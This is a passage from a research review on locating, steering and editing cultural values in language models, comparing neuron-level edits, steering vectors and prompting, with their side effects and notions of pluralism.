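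In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared facts and rules of behaviour more directly. They taught Llama-3.1-8B several kinds of material by training small additions to its early, middle or late layers. Late layers were the best of the three for learning facts. For rules about how to respond in a certain situation, late layers were also best for learning the response, but middle layers were best for learning when not to give it. Most of the differences they had predicted between layers also appeared in other model families.

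An edit meant for Egyptian families needs both parts of such a rule. If the edit were confined to late layers, it might also change the model's advice to Norwegian families. Ramnauth and Scassellati used artificial rules, though, and didn't test values.

### Training around culture neurons

Yamamoto and colleagues came closest to testing this directly for culture. They used their map of culture-general neurons to decide which parts of Gemma-3-12b to train, ranking the model's modules (its MLPs and attention components) by how many of these neurons each contained. They trained the modules with the most in one version and modules with none in the other, changing about 10% of the model's parameters each time.

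Yamamoto and colleagues trained either the culture-rich modules or the others for 600 steps on QNLI or MRPC, two of the general language tasks from the masking experiments. Neither task concerns culture. Both versions improved on the task they were trained for. Scores on BLEnD and CulturalBench fell when they trained the culture-rich modules, but hardly changed when they trained the others.

This is useful to a developer who wants to improve a model's general abilities without damaging its cultural knowledge. But it doesn't establish that the culture-general neurons caused the difference. The culture-rich modules were all MLPs in the early and middle layers, while the others were mainly attention modules near the start and modules of both kinds near the end. Training early and middle MLPs might harm many kinds of knowledge, however many culture-general neurons they contain. A fairer test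 would compare MLPs at similar depths that contain different numbers of these neurons.

The experiment shows where not to train if the aim is to preserve cultural knowledge, but it doesn't show where to edit that knowledge, and it provides even less evidence about values. A module that is easy to damage isn't necessarily the best place to make a precise change, just as a layer with a large tracing effect isn't necessarily the best place to edit a fact.

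Yamamoto and colleagues suggest two ways to add cultural knowledge, but leave both to future work. One is to use knowledge-editing methods on the culture-rich modules. The other is to train only the neurons within those modules that aren't culture-general, so that the model can learn new knowledge without losing what it already has. The two would change different weights, and the fine-tuning results don't show which is better.

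A map of culture neurons may also become less accurate as training continues. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) criticizes using a fixed map to guide further training, although it finds that gradient-based methods are better at identifying parts that will matter later. CULNIG uses gradients, but Yamamoto and colleagues didn't report whether the same neurons still mattered after fine-tuning.

A brief literature search found no studies that edit a cultural norm or value directly in a model's weights, although some may exist. A useful first study would make the same edit separately in several places, including culture-rich MLPs and other MLPs at similar depths, and compare the edited models' advice on new dilemmas in more than one language. It could then retrain those models on unrelated material to see whether the old leaning returns.

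## What else changes when a cultural value is shifted

Steering a model toward obedience may also change its answers about religion, lower its scores on reasoning tests or make its writing worse. Most of the evidence on these side effects comes from steering rather than weight edits. In these experiments, other values nearly always change too. General abilities are usually less affected, but the same method can work well on one model or prompt and badly on another.

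### Moving along one axis of the cultural map

In the most direct test, Dang and colleagues steered small versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen along each axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map and measured how far the models moved along both axes. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the map's ten survey questions into dilemmas. A question about the importance of religion, for example, became a choice between supporting and opposing a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. Two people and an AI model checked the 300 test dilemmas for relevance, neutrality and realism, and a majority accepted 296.

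For each dilemma, the researchers compared the model's raw scores for the two answer letters:

P = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a is the score for the secular or self-expressive option, and b is the score for the traditional or survival-oriented one. P is 0.50 when the scores are equal and 0.73 when a is higher by 1. The researchers averaged P over the dilemmas for each survey question, converted the averages to the survey's own scales, and placed the model on the map using the same method as for countries.

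They chose the steering strength that brought the model closest to a target country (Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam). To measure side effects, they defined an entanglement ratio:

E = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the intended axis|

A ratio of 0 means that the model moved only as intended. Gemma's average was 0.77, so moving it one unit along the intended axis also moved it 0.77 units along the other, on average. On the map, that is about 38 degrees from the intended direction.

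The table shows the average ratio for steering alone, followed by the ratio when the prompt also described a person from the target country.

| Model | All dilemmas | Family | Legal | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.56 → 0.59 | 0.77 → 0.67 | 0.88 → 0.89 |
| Llama | 0.72 → 0.53 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.52 → 0.36 | 0.81 → 0.83 |
| Qwen | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.83 → 0.72 | 0.79 → 0.71 | 0.73 → 0.80 |

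Adding the description lowered the overall ratio in all three models, but only Llama's fell by much. In workplace dilemmas, the ratio rose slightly in every model. Dang and colleagues suggest that professional norms are especially tightly coupled. Qwen is an exception, since with steering alone its ratio was lowest in workplace dilemmas.

The descriptions appear to contain mistakes. Dang and colleagues built them from World Values Survey averages, yet the person from Mexico is "Not at all happy" and the one from Denmark is "Not very happy". Most people in both countries tell interviewers they are happy, so the researchers may have read the happiness scale backwards. Such mistakes don't affect the ratios for steering alone.

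The ratio also doesn't show how far a model moved. At a strength of 0.2, a vector for the survival and self-expression axis moved Qwen 0.15 units toward self-expression in workplace dilemmas and 0.22 units toward survival in legal ones. The overall movement was almost exactly zero, so a ratio that divides by it is useless to a developer. A vector for the same axis moved Gemma 2.3 units along the other axis in legal dilemmas.

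A model can sometimes reach its target even when the axes are coupled. With both the vector and the description, Qwen's distance from India fell from 3.59 map units to 0.63, and its distance from Vietnam fell from 2.97 to 0.30. With the description alone, it stayed 2.40 units from India and 2.87 from Vietnam. The two methods evidently push Qwen in different directions, so combining them can move it to positions that neither reaches alone. But each position summarizes ten answers, and a model could land close to Vietnam with several wrong answers whose errors cancel out.

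Combining the description with the vector can fail. In all three kinds of dilemma, the combination moved Gemma away from Denmark on the survival and self-expression axis, though closer on the other axis. Gemma was 1.19 units from Denmark with the description alone, and adding the vector increased the distance to 1.63.

### Comparing the coupling with human data

Dang and colleagues suggest the coupling may not be an artifact, because the two axes are also correlated among people. The correlation across countries is 0.474, so a country one standard deviation higher on one axis is, on average, 0.474 standard deviations higher on the other. A model that copied this pattern would have a ratio of about 0.47 in standardized units, well below the 0.72 to 0.81 the researchers measured.

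The comparison is rough because the entanglement ratio uses map units, and countries may be more spread out on one axis than on the other. This would raise the expected ratio for steering along the narrower axis and lower it for steering along the wider one, and the published averages combine the two cases. If they give both equal weight, countries would have to be almost three times as spread out on one axis for the human correlation to produce a ratio of 0.77. Random movement also raises the ratio, which counts shifts in either direction as positive. From these figures, the models' values seem more tightly coupled than those of countries, but the size of the difference is unclear.

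Even if a model's values shifted together exactly as they correlate across countries, an edit could cause errors, because many countries don't follow the overall trend. Latin American countries tend to combine traditional values with fairly strong self-expression, and many formerly communist countries are secular but oriented toward survival. To match either group, a developer may need to move a model along one axis without moving it along the other. A correlation between countries also doesn't show that people who change their minds about obedience will change their minds about religion.

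### Schwartz's circle of values

Shalom Schwartz's theory predicts in more detail which values should move together. It arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones, such as benevolence and universalism, close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. In a version with 20 values, following rules is next to tradition and exactly opposite the freedom to choose one's own actions. That opposition is close to the contrast between obedience and independence. Steering a model toward obedience should therefore also make its answers favour tradition more, and novelty and excitement less.

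Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors have this structure. They assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that supports a value and one that is neutral. They then calculated a vector for each of the 20 values with several steering methods, subtracted the average of all 20, and measured how similar each pair of vectors was. The theory predicts a similarity of

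T = cos(k × 18°)

where k is the number of steps between the two values on the circle. Neighbouring values should have a similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and opposite values −1.

The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured similarities in Qwen3.5-9B, before and after instruction tuning. The last column shows how many percentage points steering added, before tuning, to the share of answers that supported the target value.

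| Source of the vectors | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain on target value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged SAE features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Model's activations, without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| Learned from preferred answers (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| Learned by raising the probability of chosen answers | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |

Vectors made by averaging activations partly recovered the circle, but a correlation of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the variation in rank unexplained. Learned vectors changed the target value almost as much but hardly reflected the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues suspect that learned vectors produce the right answer through shortcuts, without representing what the value means. YaPO, the cultural steering method, also learns its vector from preferred answers and might have the same weakness, but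 Abootorabi and colleagues didn't test it.

The vectors for neighbouring values could look alike because they come from similar texts, since an argument about following rules often mentions tradition too. The researchers repeated the analysis on examples chosen to express a single value where possible. The correlations fell, but averaged vectors still followed the circle better than learned vectors did.

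They also steered the model toward each value and measured its answers on the other 19. Methods that recovered the circle more accurately were also better at raising compatible values and lowering opposing ones. However, the researchers first removed each vector's average effect on all the other values, so a vector that raised all 20 values by nearly the same amount could still do well. The results show which values move more than others, but not whether the total side effect is small.

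Because the correlations are weaker after instruction tuning, the circle is a poorer guide to which values steering will disturb in tuned models. This is a problem for developers, since most people use tuned models. The size of the disturbance is also hard to predict from the change in the target value. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that interventions with similar effects on the target can shift other values very differently, although the trade-offs broadly resemble those between human values. When *VALUEFLOW* (2026) steered models toward two opposed values at once, one often dominated the other, as conformity did with hedonism.

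### Predicting which values will move

A circle also implies that two values affect each other in the same way, but the effects of steering often depend on which one is steered. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models and scored their answers on 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and taking initiative. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. When two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

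No measure of similarity between two vectors can predict such a pair, because it is the same in both directions. The best measure Ong and colleagues tried explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. Their method estimates how a vector's effect will travel through later layers, using only runs of the unsteered model. For the side effects it flagged as important, it predicted the direction of change correctly 68% to 78% of the time. The study covers behaviours rather than cultural values, but a developer could use a similar forecast to decide which values to test most carefully.

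Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, drew causal graphs with arrows from each value to the values it seems to affect. They questioned Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B about 17 values while varying the role in the prompt (a name, gender, job and personality type) and which of 25 SAE features they amplified. This produced 2,525 sets of scores, and a standard algorithm inferred the arrows from the statistical relationships among the scores.

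The researchers then tested the graphs with new roles and questions. When a value changed, the values that the graph predicted would also change did so 57% to 74% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of steering. But values predicted to stay the same also changed 46% to 56% of the time. For comparison, GPT-4o drew a graph based on Schwartz's theory. In both models, the values that this graph predicted would change did so less often than the other values.

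Kang and colleagues conclude that models' values have a different structure from people's. This is compatible with the partial match that Abootorabi and colleagues found, since both models in the causal study were instruction-tuned. However, the arrows may not represent real causes. A new role can change several values at once, and the algorithm could then draw an arrow between two values that don't influence each other. The graphs can still help with prediction, but changing the value at the start of an arrow may not change the one at its end.

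Giving the model a role changed an average of 14.6 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while amplifying an SAE feature changed only about four in either model. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that SAE steering is more precise. But a role gives the model a new name, job and personality, so we would expect it to change many values. A fairer comparison would use an instruction that names a single value and count how many others change.

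### When a change in another value is an error

Some changes in other values are part of the intended change. In a dilemma between obedience and independence, a model that recommends obedience more often must recommend independence less often. A shift toward tradition may also be appropriate if the people the model advises hold more traditional values than its current answers reflect.

One reasonable test is to compare each value that moved with survey data from the intended population. If steering toward obedience also moves the model's answers about religion closer to Egyptians' answers, the change may be welcome. If it moves them past the Egyptian average, or makes the model express more national pride than Egyptians do, the change is an error. The same side effect can therefore be right for one country and wrong for another. Gemma's movement away from Denmark fails this test, even if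 it fits the correlation between the two axes. The test doesn't work when the user hasn't named a country, because there is no population to compare the answers with.

Researchers also have to check that the model's values have changed and not just the style of its answers. In the study by Ong and colleagues, a single pattern, mostly the difference between short and elaborate answers, explained about 64% of the variation in side effects. Elaborate answers can mention more values, so a judge could conclude that several values had become stronger. Length alone explained at most 19% of the effects, but a study of values should still compare answers of similar length.

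### Separating one value from the rest

Some side effects occur because the steering vectors for different values overlap, and a developer can correct for this. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, tried such a correction with four values from debates about climate change: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors built from contrasting prompts overlapped by 0.70 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. With an overlap of 0.70, moving the model one unit along the vector for one value also moves it 0.70 units along the vector for the other.

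The correction chooses the strength of every vector at once:

α = G⁻¹w

Here w lists how far the developer wants to move each value, G contains the overlaps, and α gives the strengths to use. Suppose two vectors overlap by 0.70 and the developer wants to move only the first value, by one unit. The formula gives strengths of 1.96 for the first vector and −1.37 for the second. The resulting movement is 1.96 − 0.70 × 1.37, or 1, along the first vector and 0.70 × 1.96 − 1.37, or 0, along the second. A developer who wants two related values to rise together can enter a positive amount for each in w.

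The correction is exact for the activations at the layer where the developer adds the vectors, but later layers can still mix the values. Pan and colleagues had another model compare steered and unsteered answers to 200 questions. They took the share of comparisons in which the steered answer put more emphasis on the target value, then subtracted spillover, the corresponding share for a value that wasn't the target. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correction raised this difference from 5.9 percentage points to 14.0. Instructing the model to emphasize the target value, without steering, gave a difference of 16.9 points, which was not significantly different from the result for corrected steering. Combining the instruction with corrected steering at a readjusted strength gave 27.7.

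Most of the improvement from the correction came from lower scores on the other values. The target's share rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%, while spillover fell from 49.4% to 42.9%. Spillover would be 50% if steering left the other values unchanged, so the corrected answers emphasized them less than the unsteered answers did. That suits a user who wants an answer focused on social justice, but not a developer who wants to change one cultural value and preserve the rest. For that developer, the uncorrected vectors did better on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same correction raised the difference between target share and spillover only from 1.0 to 3.4 points.

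Editing neurons may be another way to limit side effects. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, trained a probe for each of ten Schwartz values, then found the neurons whose output pointed most strongly with or against the probe's direction. While the model runs, their method changes each selected neuron's activation m:

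m′ = m × (1 + sign(m) × sign(s) × β)

The sign of s is positive if the neuron supports the value and negative if it opposes it, and β sets the strength. With β at 0.5, a supporting neuron's activation rises from 2 to 3, and an opposing neuron's falls from 2 to 1.

In Llama-3-8B, this method changed the target values more than either of two methods that steer along directions. Yang and colleagues compared its "value leakage" with that of one of the two, and it leaked less. Leakage is the unintended increase in another value, divided by the increase that steering toward that other value would produce. If steering toward achievement raises power by 10 points, and steering toward power raises it by 40, the leakage is 0.25. Most of the remaining leakage was between related values.

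Yang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that changing selected neurons can shift a value with fewer side effects than adding a direction. Their results don't show that values are stored in those neurons, because the method chooses neurons for their effect along a direction. The leakage score also leaves out decreases, so a method could suppress every opposing value and still look precise. They tested general values without linking them to countries, and nobody seems to have compared changing neurons with adding a direction on a cultural value.

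### Effects on general abilities

Dang and colleagues used 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of academic knowledge, to check whether steering damaged general abilities. The table shows the percentage correct, averaged over the four target countries.

| Condition | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering or description | 60.8 | 58.5 | 73.4 |
| Detailed description of a person | 56.2 | 59.8 | 71.9 |
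| Steering alone | 56.4 | 56.1 | 70.7 |
| Description and steering | 53.6 | 57.5 | 70.0 |
| Description and steering, vector calculated with the description | 53.0 | 56.7 | 70.4 |

The largest loss was 7.8 points, in Gemma, and the description alone accounted for 4.6 points. Asking a model to answer as an ordinary person from India may lead it to answer less like an expert, even if its values don't change. Llama and Qwen lost at most 3.4 points. These losses are much smaller than the 25 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost on commonsense questions when Yamamoto and colleagues masked its culture-general neurons. However, that comparison involves a different model and test.

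A knowledge test may miss the most likely kinds of damage. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering's side effects, found that steering consistently affected social behaviour and moral judgements most, while reasoning declined little. A developer who steers a cultural value should therefore check moral questions outside that value especially closely. Ong and colleagues note that steering can also weaken a model's safety training.

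Standard checks can also miss damage to the model's writing. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that common detectors of repetition and abnormal length did not flag some steered texts whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Dang and colleagues monitored perplexity, which stayed close to normal at a strength of 0.2 and rose at higher strengths. But repetitive text can have low perplexity because it is easy to predict, so their check might not have caught this problem. A developer should also have people read the steered answers.

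### Whether steering works reliably

An average effect can hide prompts on which steering does the opposite of what a developer wants. For example, if a developer wants more obedient answers and a vector raises their probability by 20 points in 70% of dilemmas but lowers it by 10 points in the other 30%, the average is still an 11-point increase.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering is unreliable, using 36 sets of two-option questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the pairs of examples used to build the vector differed in similar directions, and when examples of the behaviour and its opposite were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

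Before steering, a developer can check whether the difference between obedient and independent choices points in the same direction in stories about school as in stories about marriage. If it doesn't, the average of the two directions may work poorly for both. Dang and colleagues found large differences between family, legal and workplace dilemmas, which suggests that this could be a problem for cultural values.

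Success in one model is also weak evidence of success in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three established methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method, which adjusts a model's output by comparing its layers, raised an early Llama model's score on a truthfulness test from 26% to 32%. It made no difference to Llama 3 8B and lowered Qwen 2 72B's score from 44% to 39%. The other two methods, which use vectors to make a model perform a task without examples, also had very different results across models. None of the three targets values, but these differences are a reason to repeat cultural steering experiments on more than a few small models.

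Even within one model, changing the steering strength can have unexpected effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied an SAE feature in Qwen3-1.7B that seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced this to zero, although its label suggests that disclaimers should become more common. At half that strength, the model adopted a contemplative, philosophical voice, but only a minority of its answers were fully coherent.

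Changing several features at once can also have effects that changing each one alone does not. When the researchers suppressed any one of three features related to philosophical language, recipes and instructions for changing a tyre remained intact. When they suppressed all three, the instructions stayed grammatical but lost much of their content, with placeholders where the ingredients or tools should have been. Random changes of the same overall size rarely did this. Several cultural steering methods combine many features, so testing each feature separately isn't enough.

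### Damage from weight edits

Researchers who edit facts by changing a model's weights have found many of the same problems. Da Silva and colleagues summarize studies from 2023 and 2024 in which edits created conflicts between facts, distorted existing knowledge, or worked in one context but failed in another. Dang and colleagues cite two more studies from 2024, one on the "ripple effects" of edits and one reporting that a few edits can cause a model to collapse.

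Ripple effects are the other changes that should follow from an edit. If an editor changes a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris, the model should also say that the Space Needle is in France. Logic determines many of these consequences when the edit changes a fact, but an editor changing a value has only survey data and theories such as Schwartz's, which describe tendencies. It is therefore harder to tell whether a change in another answer is damage or a consequence of the value edit.

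In more recent results, whether changing weights or steering did more harm depended on the model. Yang and colleagues compared the two on MMLU, averaging over edits toward ten values. Fine-tuning lowered scores by 2.0 to 2.7 points in three models. They describe this as the largest loss in every model, but their own figures show that difference-of-means steering lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 6.9 points. The same kind of steering changed the two Llama models' scores by less than a point.

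The clearer advantage of steering is that a developer can limit a vector to certain requests, such as those for advice about a family in Egypt. A weight edit also affects a user who asks about Norway, so the developer has to find its side effects before releasing the model.

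## Does targeted editing make a model more pluralistic?

Whether an edit makes a model more pluralistic depends on which kind of pluralism the developer wants, and most cultural steering experiments test only one kind. For example, editing a model to favour obedience when it advises Egyptian families replaces one leaning with another. The new leaning may suit more Egyptians, but the model could still give all of them the same advice.

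### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to serve people with differing values. One is "Overton pluralism", named after a political term for the range of views that a public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, including any that a significant part of the population agrees with. If a user asked whether a ten-year-old should stay in the club her father chose, the model would give the case for obeying him and the case for letting her decide.

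A model with steerable pluralism gives answers that faithfully reflect the culture, philosophy or value that the user or developer specifies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts cultural alignment and personalization in this category.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. Since 56% of Egyptians in the World Values Survey chose obedience as an important quality in a child, a model matched to Egypt would choose it 56% of the time.

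These forms suit different tasks. A researcher piloting a survey needs the model to give each answer about as often as the surveyed population would. A parent who wants advice gains nothing from a model that recommends obedience or independence at random, even if the odds match the national figures. It would be more useful for the parent to hear both views, or to get advice that fits what they have said about their family.

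### What prompts, vectors and edits can each do

| | Present several views | Adapt on request | Match a population's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Ask for the main views | Name the country or value | Ask for the percentage who hold each view |
| Steering vector | Would need a vector for balance, not for one value | Add the vector only to certain requests | Feasible for one question, difficult for many |
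| Weight edit | Would need to teach a way of answering, not one answer | Works only if the edit depends on context | Would need to set a separate share for each question |

Researchers can attempt all three with a prompt. For the third, *Speak vs. Know* (2026) prompts the model with a group's answers to related questions and has it estimate the percentage of the group that would give each answer to a new one. Like the shares that Daryani and colleagues asked for, these percentages show what the model knows, not how it advises.

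A steering vector for obedience is best suited to adapting a model's answers on request. Matching the spread of answers in a population is harder because one steering strength has to work for every question. Suppose a vector raises the probability of the obedient answer from 30% to 56% in one dilemma, as the developer intended. If it shifts the model's scores by the same amount in a second dilemma, where the probability starts at 50%, the probability rises to 75%, regardless of how people in that country would answer.

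*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) found a similar problem in a task unrelated to culture, interpreting what a sentence implies. Steering at a fixed strength produced more implied readings in all four models tested, but it largely erased the differences between items, and their order before steering hardly correlated with their order afterwards. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* avoids a fixed shift by adjusting the model's answers separately for each scenario.

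A weight edit fits pluralism least well, because it applies to every user unless it also teaches the model when to use the new value. Broader training is more flexible. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes GDPO, which uses each country's distribution of opinion as its target. Neither method requires finding the neurons that hold a value.

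### A country split 60 to 40

Suppose 60% of a country's people favour obedience in a certain dilemma and 40% favour independence. A developer steers a model until it recommends obedience every time. The model then scores 100% on a test that compares it with the majority, and 60% on a test that compares it with randomly chosen residents. A model that reproduced the 60–40 split would score only 60% on the first test and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on the second, so a model scores higher on both tests by ignoring the minority.

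Comparing whole distributions gives a different result. One common measure is the total variation distance:

d = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of people who choose answer k, and qₖ is the share of the model's answers that choose it. The model that always recommends obedience is at a distance of ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4 from the country, while one that reproduces the country's split is at 0. A model that picks at random is only 0.1 away, because random answers look representative when a population is close to evenly divided, as in the survey comparisons by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

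Aiming for an average can produce a view that nobody holds. If 60% of a country's people answer 2 on a ten-point scale and 40% answer 9, the mean is 4.8. A model that always answers 5 is within 0.2 points of that mean, although nobody in the country answered 5.

Dang and colleagues chose the steering strength that brought each model closest to a country's average position, but models with different patterns of answers can have the same average. An average probability of 0.60 for obedience could come from a model that gives it a 60% probability in every dilemma, or from one that is certain of obedience in six of every ten dilemmas and of independence in the other four. If the developer has the model always give its most likely answer, the first model will recommend obedience every time.

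Models may also give a narrow range of answers before anyone edits them. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions or satisfy human raters. On opinion questions, every trained version's answers were further from the human answers than its base model's were, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. For Japan, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in Gemma 7B and from 0.40 to 0.55 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only from 0.42 to 0.43 in GPT-3. These models are old, but if newer ones have the same problem, changing which answer a model prefers won't restore the missing variety.

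### Variety and stereotypes in stories

Open-ended writing tests variety more directly. In the 2025 preprint of their study, Veselovsky and colleagues gave models 24 requests, such as a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 answers to each. They converted the answers to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Naming the user's country made the answers more alike in all five models.

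The researchers also steered Gemma-2-9b without naming a country. To measure stereotyping, they had GPT-4o pick which of two texts relied more on cultural stereotypes. Higher numbers in the table mean more similar or more stereotypical answers.

| Language | Similarity: no country named | Similarity: country named | Similarity: steered | Stereotyping: country named | Stereotyping: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
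| Bengali | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.359 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| English | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.403 | 0.156 |
| French | 0.341 | 0.374 | 0.352 | 0.192 | 0.267 |
| Russian | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.283 | 0.158 | 0.089 |
| Turkish | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.103 |

In Turkish, naming the country in the prompt raised similarity by 0.038, and steering raised it by 0.015. Steered answers were more varied than prompted ones in every language, and less stereotypical in every language but French. GPT-4o rated them more faithful to the culture in every language but Turkish.

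The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. For stereotyping, the margins of error for prompting and steering overlap in every language except English. The English similarity scores are also uncertain, because another table in the preprint gives 0.297 instead of 0.339 when the prompt names the country. The lower figure would remove most of steering's advantage. No one from the cultures concerned judged the texts, and Veselovsky and colleagues recommend a user study.

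Steering may also have preserved variety simply by changing the answers less, since it recovered only part of the gain in cultural accuracy that came from naming the country in the prompt. If fewer of the stories are recognizably Turkish, they have less in common. A fairer comparison would adjust the steering strength and the prompt until both methods produced equally accurate answers, then measure variety.

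In the preprint's abstract, Veselovsky and colleagues claim that steered answers keep the variety of unprompted ones and reduce stereotypes. They are more cautious in the abstract of the 2026 conference version, where they drop this claim and describe "a fundamental trade-off between localization accuracy and output diversity". The earlier measurements may still be correct, but a trade-off would fit the simpler explanation.

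Stories can also look culturally varied without differing much in plot or values. Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, had five models write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. They trained a classifier to identify the nationality from the text, then removed the words most closely associated with each nationality until the classifier could no longer do so, which took 9% to 17% of the vocabulary. The remaining text was more alike across nationalities than the original stories, which suggests the models were putting local names, foods and places into a common template.

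The words that marked a story's nationality could cause harm. For 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, they were offensive on average. Bhatt and colleagues tested prompting, not steering, on models that are now outdated, but their method would be a useful check on steering. Khanuja and colleagues found that steering produced rarer cultural references than prompting did, but a model can use rarer references, such as a less common snack in place of a samosa, without changing the story's moral.

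### The case for leaving the internals alone

If a sentence in the prompt can adapt a model to a country, a developer may not need to edit the model. Tao and colleagues tested this by asking their ten questions again, naming each of the 107 countries and territories. This cultural prompting brought GPT-4o closer to the survey data for 71% of the countries and territories, GPT-4 for 78% and GPT-4 Turbo for 81%. GPT-4o's average distance from the survey data fell from 2.42 to 1.57 map units.

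The results varied widely around the average. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland, the country it matched best by default, rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 survey questions about 13 countries in each country's language. They compared asking in that language alone with three ways of naming the country: the user says where they are from, the model plays a person from there, or the model predicts how such a person would answer. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much closer each approach's answers were to the survey results than the model's default English answers were.

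| Model | Language only | User's country | Role play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best in three models and tied with role play in Claude. It reduced GPT-5.4's distance from the survey from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because the researchers compared a single answer with a whole population's answers. When a country is split 60 to 40 on a question, even the best single answer is 0.4 away.

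The "user's country" column is the most relevant to ordinary advice, since people rarely ask a chatbot to predict what their compatriots would say. The gains in that column are small, and Qwen's answers moved slightly away from the survey. Models therefore adapt best when asked to describe a population, and much less when a member of that population asks a question.

All four models had trouble with Great Britain, Canada and the United States, as GPT-4o had with Finland. Qwen's predictions for all three countries were worse than its default answers. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, familiar contrasts better than small differences between similar countries. Their results by topic fit this, since gains were largest on religion and smaller or negative on trust in institutions.

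Other studies also find partial success. *The American Ghost in the Machine* reports distances from six countries that imply a 14% improvement for GPT-5 but only 4% for GPT-4.1. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to optimize the prompts, which can improve the average result but still fails for some countries.

Another option is to let the model search the web. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) found that this improved multiple-choice answers about cultural norms and institutions. But it also increased the risk of stereotyped judgements, and human evaluators didn't find the resulting text more culturally familiar.

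Even so, prompting has practical advantages over editing. It works on models whose weights are private, and naming a country usually changes answers more accurately than a simple steering vector does. Users can also write, read and correct the instruction. Someone who says "my family is Egyptian, but we want our daughter to decide for herself" gives the model information that no national vector contains.

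### Adapters for different groups

Training can also give a model several sets of adjustments to switch between. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuMA* that a single set of weights trained on conflicting values tends toward a bland average, which they call mean collapse. Their system keeps the original weights fixed and adds eight small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, to the layers it modifies.

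CuMA first turns a person's details into a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", and converts it to an embedding, e. A component called the router combines this with the model's current activation, h, and scores the adapters:

s = W[h ⊕ e] and h′ = W₀h + Σ gᵢBᵢAᵢh

The symbol ⊕ means joining the two lists of numbers, and W holds the router's trained weights. The router uses only the two adapters with the highest scores. In the second formula, W₀ is the original weight matrix, BᵢAᵢ is adapter i, and gᵢ is that adapter's share of the total, which is zero for the six unused adapters. The model can therefore use different adapters to answer a question about raising children for a young secular Egyptian and an older religious one.

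Sun and colleagues tested CuMA on the survey questions in WorldValuesBench, giving the model each person's demographic profile. The table shows the percentage correct, followed by the distance between the model's probabilities and the human distribution (lower is better).

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
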